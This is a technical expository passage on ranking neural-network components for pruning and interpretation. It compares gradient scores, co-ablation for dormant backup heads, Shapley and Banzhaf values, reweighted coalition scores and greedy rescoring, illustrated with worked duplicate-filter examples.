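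*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to reverse or sort sequences. The paper calls components "Hidden Heroes" if gradient scores rank them too low compared with their measured effects, and "Gradient Bloats" if gradient scores rank them too high. On reversal, removing the Heroes lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on average and removing the Bloats lowered it by 10, so the gradient ranking was wrong. On sorting, removing the Bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by only 3.1% per component, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8%. Checking the gradient scores against single removals would have suggested that the scores were too high, but they were a better indication of the effect of removing the whole group.

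A backup part may do nothing until the part it replaces is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that scores of single parts in the intact model can't distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant part. Its method removes the main parts first, then ranks the others by how much the effect of removing each one grows. The test case was a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small that supply the right name at the end of a sentence. Earlier researchers had already identified the backups for these heads. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model.

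Shapley values can detect a dormant backup because they include coalitions in which the main parts are missing. If a backup becomes active only after k main parts are removed, it contributes in 1/(k + 1) of the removal orders, since it must be the last of those k + 1 parts to be removed. But in a large model, a random order has usually removed many other parts by then, and the network may no longer work well enough for the contribution to show. Deliberately removing the suspected main parts is a more direct test.

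How well the scores predict the effect of removing parts also depends on the performance measure. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) finds that which layers look removable depends more on the data and objective used for scoring than on the search method. Across seven search methods, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy went from a median of −0.27 when the search minimised perplexity to +0.55 when it used the model's margin on task answers. The paper acknowledges that seven methods are a small sample, but a ranking that does best on perplexity need not do best on reasoning tasks.

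### The case against selecting by Shapley value

Better estimates would not help if the Shapley value were the wrong measure for choosing what to prune. Pruning requires a set of parts that work well together at one particular size. The Shapley value averages over coalitions of every size, most of which are very different from the pruned network, and it splits credit between parts that can replace each other.

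Suppose filters A and A′ are duplicates, so that having one or both adds 10 to the payoff, and filter B adds 6 regardless of the others. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 6. If only one filter can stay, we would keep B by Shapley value, for a payoff of 6, although keeping either duplicate would give 10. With ten copies of A instead of two, each has a value of 1, and removing the ten lowest-valued filters would delete all of them.

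Symmetry makes the problem worse. The best single filter to keep is A, and the best pair is A and B, so a perfect ranking would put B between the duplicates A and A′. A score that satisfies symmetry can't do this because it gives A and A′ the same rank.

*MinShap* (2026) makes the same objection for input features. In its example, three inputs and the outcome form a chain in which each variable equals the previous one plus noise, so the first two inputs are useless once the third is known. If every noise term has the same variance as the first input, and the payoff is the variance that a set of inputs explains, the Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The first two values are positive because each input helps when the later ones are missing. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but the values don't show that the third input alone is enough.

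Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, provide experimental evidence, also for input features. They took a linear model with 100 inputs, each pair with a correlation of 0.6, and revealed the inputs in order of score. The measure was the total gap between the model's full prediction and its expected prediction from the inputs revealed so far:

| Score | Total gap (lower is better) | Estimation error |
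|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effects | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley values | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Chosen weighting | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The third method compares several ways of weighting the coalition sizes, including those used by the other two scores, and chooses the one with the smallest gap. The table reports that same gap, so much of the method's lead comes from how it chooses the weighting. The difference between the first two rows doesn't have this problem, but it is modest, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.08. Results on real data are more convincing. In one dataset, the chosen weighting reduced the mean squared error to 0.53 with 10 inputs, a level the Shapley ranking never reached, even though the method didn't use squared error to choose the weighting.

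It is uncertain how far this applies to parts of a network. Kwon and Zou replace a missing input by averaging over its likely values given the others, so even small coalitions produce sensible predictions. But a network usually stops working when most of its filters are removed. Their result still shows that equal weights for all coalition sizes, which efficiency requires, need not give the best ranking.

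### Other weights, repeated scoring and a different purpose

One reply is that the irrelevant coalitions often do no harm when the payoff is accuracy. Inception-v3 fails after losing about a tenth of its filters, so in practice Ghorbani and Zou's ranking reflects networks that still have at least nine tenths of their filters. The ranking was a good predictor of the effect of removing the top filters.

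A second reply is to change how coalition sizes are weighted. Scores that drop efficiency but keep the other properties can put most of their weight on any range of sizes. In the example with duplicates, if each other filter is present with probability q, A contributes 10 × (1 − q) on average and B contributes 6. Setting q to the share of filters that will remain gives the right choice whether one or two filters are kept. With q = 1/3, the scores are 6.7, 6.7 and 6, so one of the duplicates stays. With q = 2/3, they are 3.3, 3.3 and 6, so B stays along with one duplicate.

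The Banzhaf value, which sets q to 1/2, again gives scores of 5, 5 and 6, so it is no improvement here. For Inception-v3 it would be much worse than the Shapley value. Almost all of its random coalitions would contain between 8,400 and 8,800 of the 17,216 filters, and none of those networks works, so nearly every filter would score close to zero. Changing the weights helps only if the new weights favour networks similar to the one that will remain after the removal.

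*SHAPE* (2026) goes further and uses only coalitions that occur in normal operation. It prunes experts from models that route each piece of text to a few experts, and its coalitions are the combinations that the router selected on sample data. The paper calls its score "Shapley-style" and states that it does not aim for the exact Shapley value.

Scoring the parts again after each removal deals with duplicates more directly. Once A′ is gone, A has a value of 10 and B has 6, so B is removed next and A remains. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recalculates its gradient scores for attention heads after every removal because the old scores become out of date. Researchers who select input features use similar remedies. *A Theory of Dichotomous Valuation with Applications to Variable Selection* (2018) adds features instead of removing them, choosing the most valuable one and then revaluing the rest. *Unsupervised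 Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data* (2022) skips features that largely repeat those already chosen.

Repeated scoring multiplies the computation and can still fail. If B were worth only 2, the Shapley values would be 5, 5 and 2. B would be removed first, leaving the two duplicates with a payoff of 10, although A and B together would give 12. The leave-one-out effects of 0, 0 and 2 lead to the right choice here, but they fail in other cases. For example, if a payoff of 10 requires either part C or both D and E, all three leave-one-out effects are zero, so they can't be used to choose which part to keep. The Shapley values are 6.7, 1.7 and 1.7, which correctly rank C as the part to keep.

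The last reply is that choosing a subset and explaining a network are different tasks. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues looked for small groups of neurons that reproduce VGG-16's response to a given image. Their greedy pruning method removes active neurons with low scores and leaves inactive ones in place, but removing active neurons can activate others that were inactive in the intact network. When a tenth of the neurons remained, about 69% of them had originally been inactive for that image.

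Such a subset preserves the answer without showing how the network originally produced it. Khakzar and colleagues prove that a silent neuron has a Shapley value of zero when the players are the neurons of its own layer, so a ranking by these values would not select it. Their pruning method was designed to select irrelevant neurons, but a method that learned which neurons to keep also selected some silent ones, about 8% with its best starting point. This is not a problem for compression, because a neuron that works well in the smaller network is worth keeping whatever it did before.
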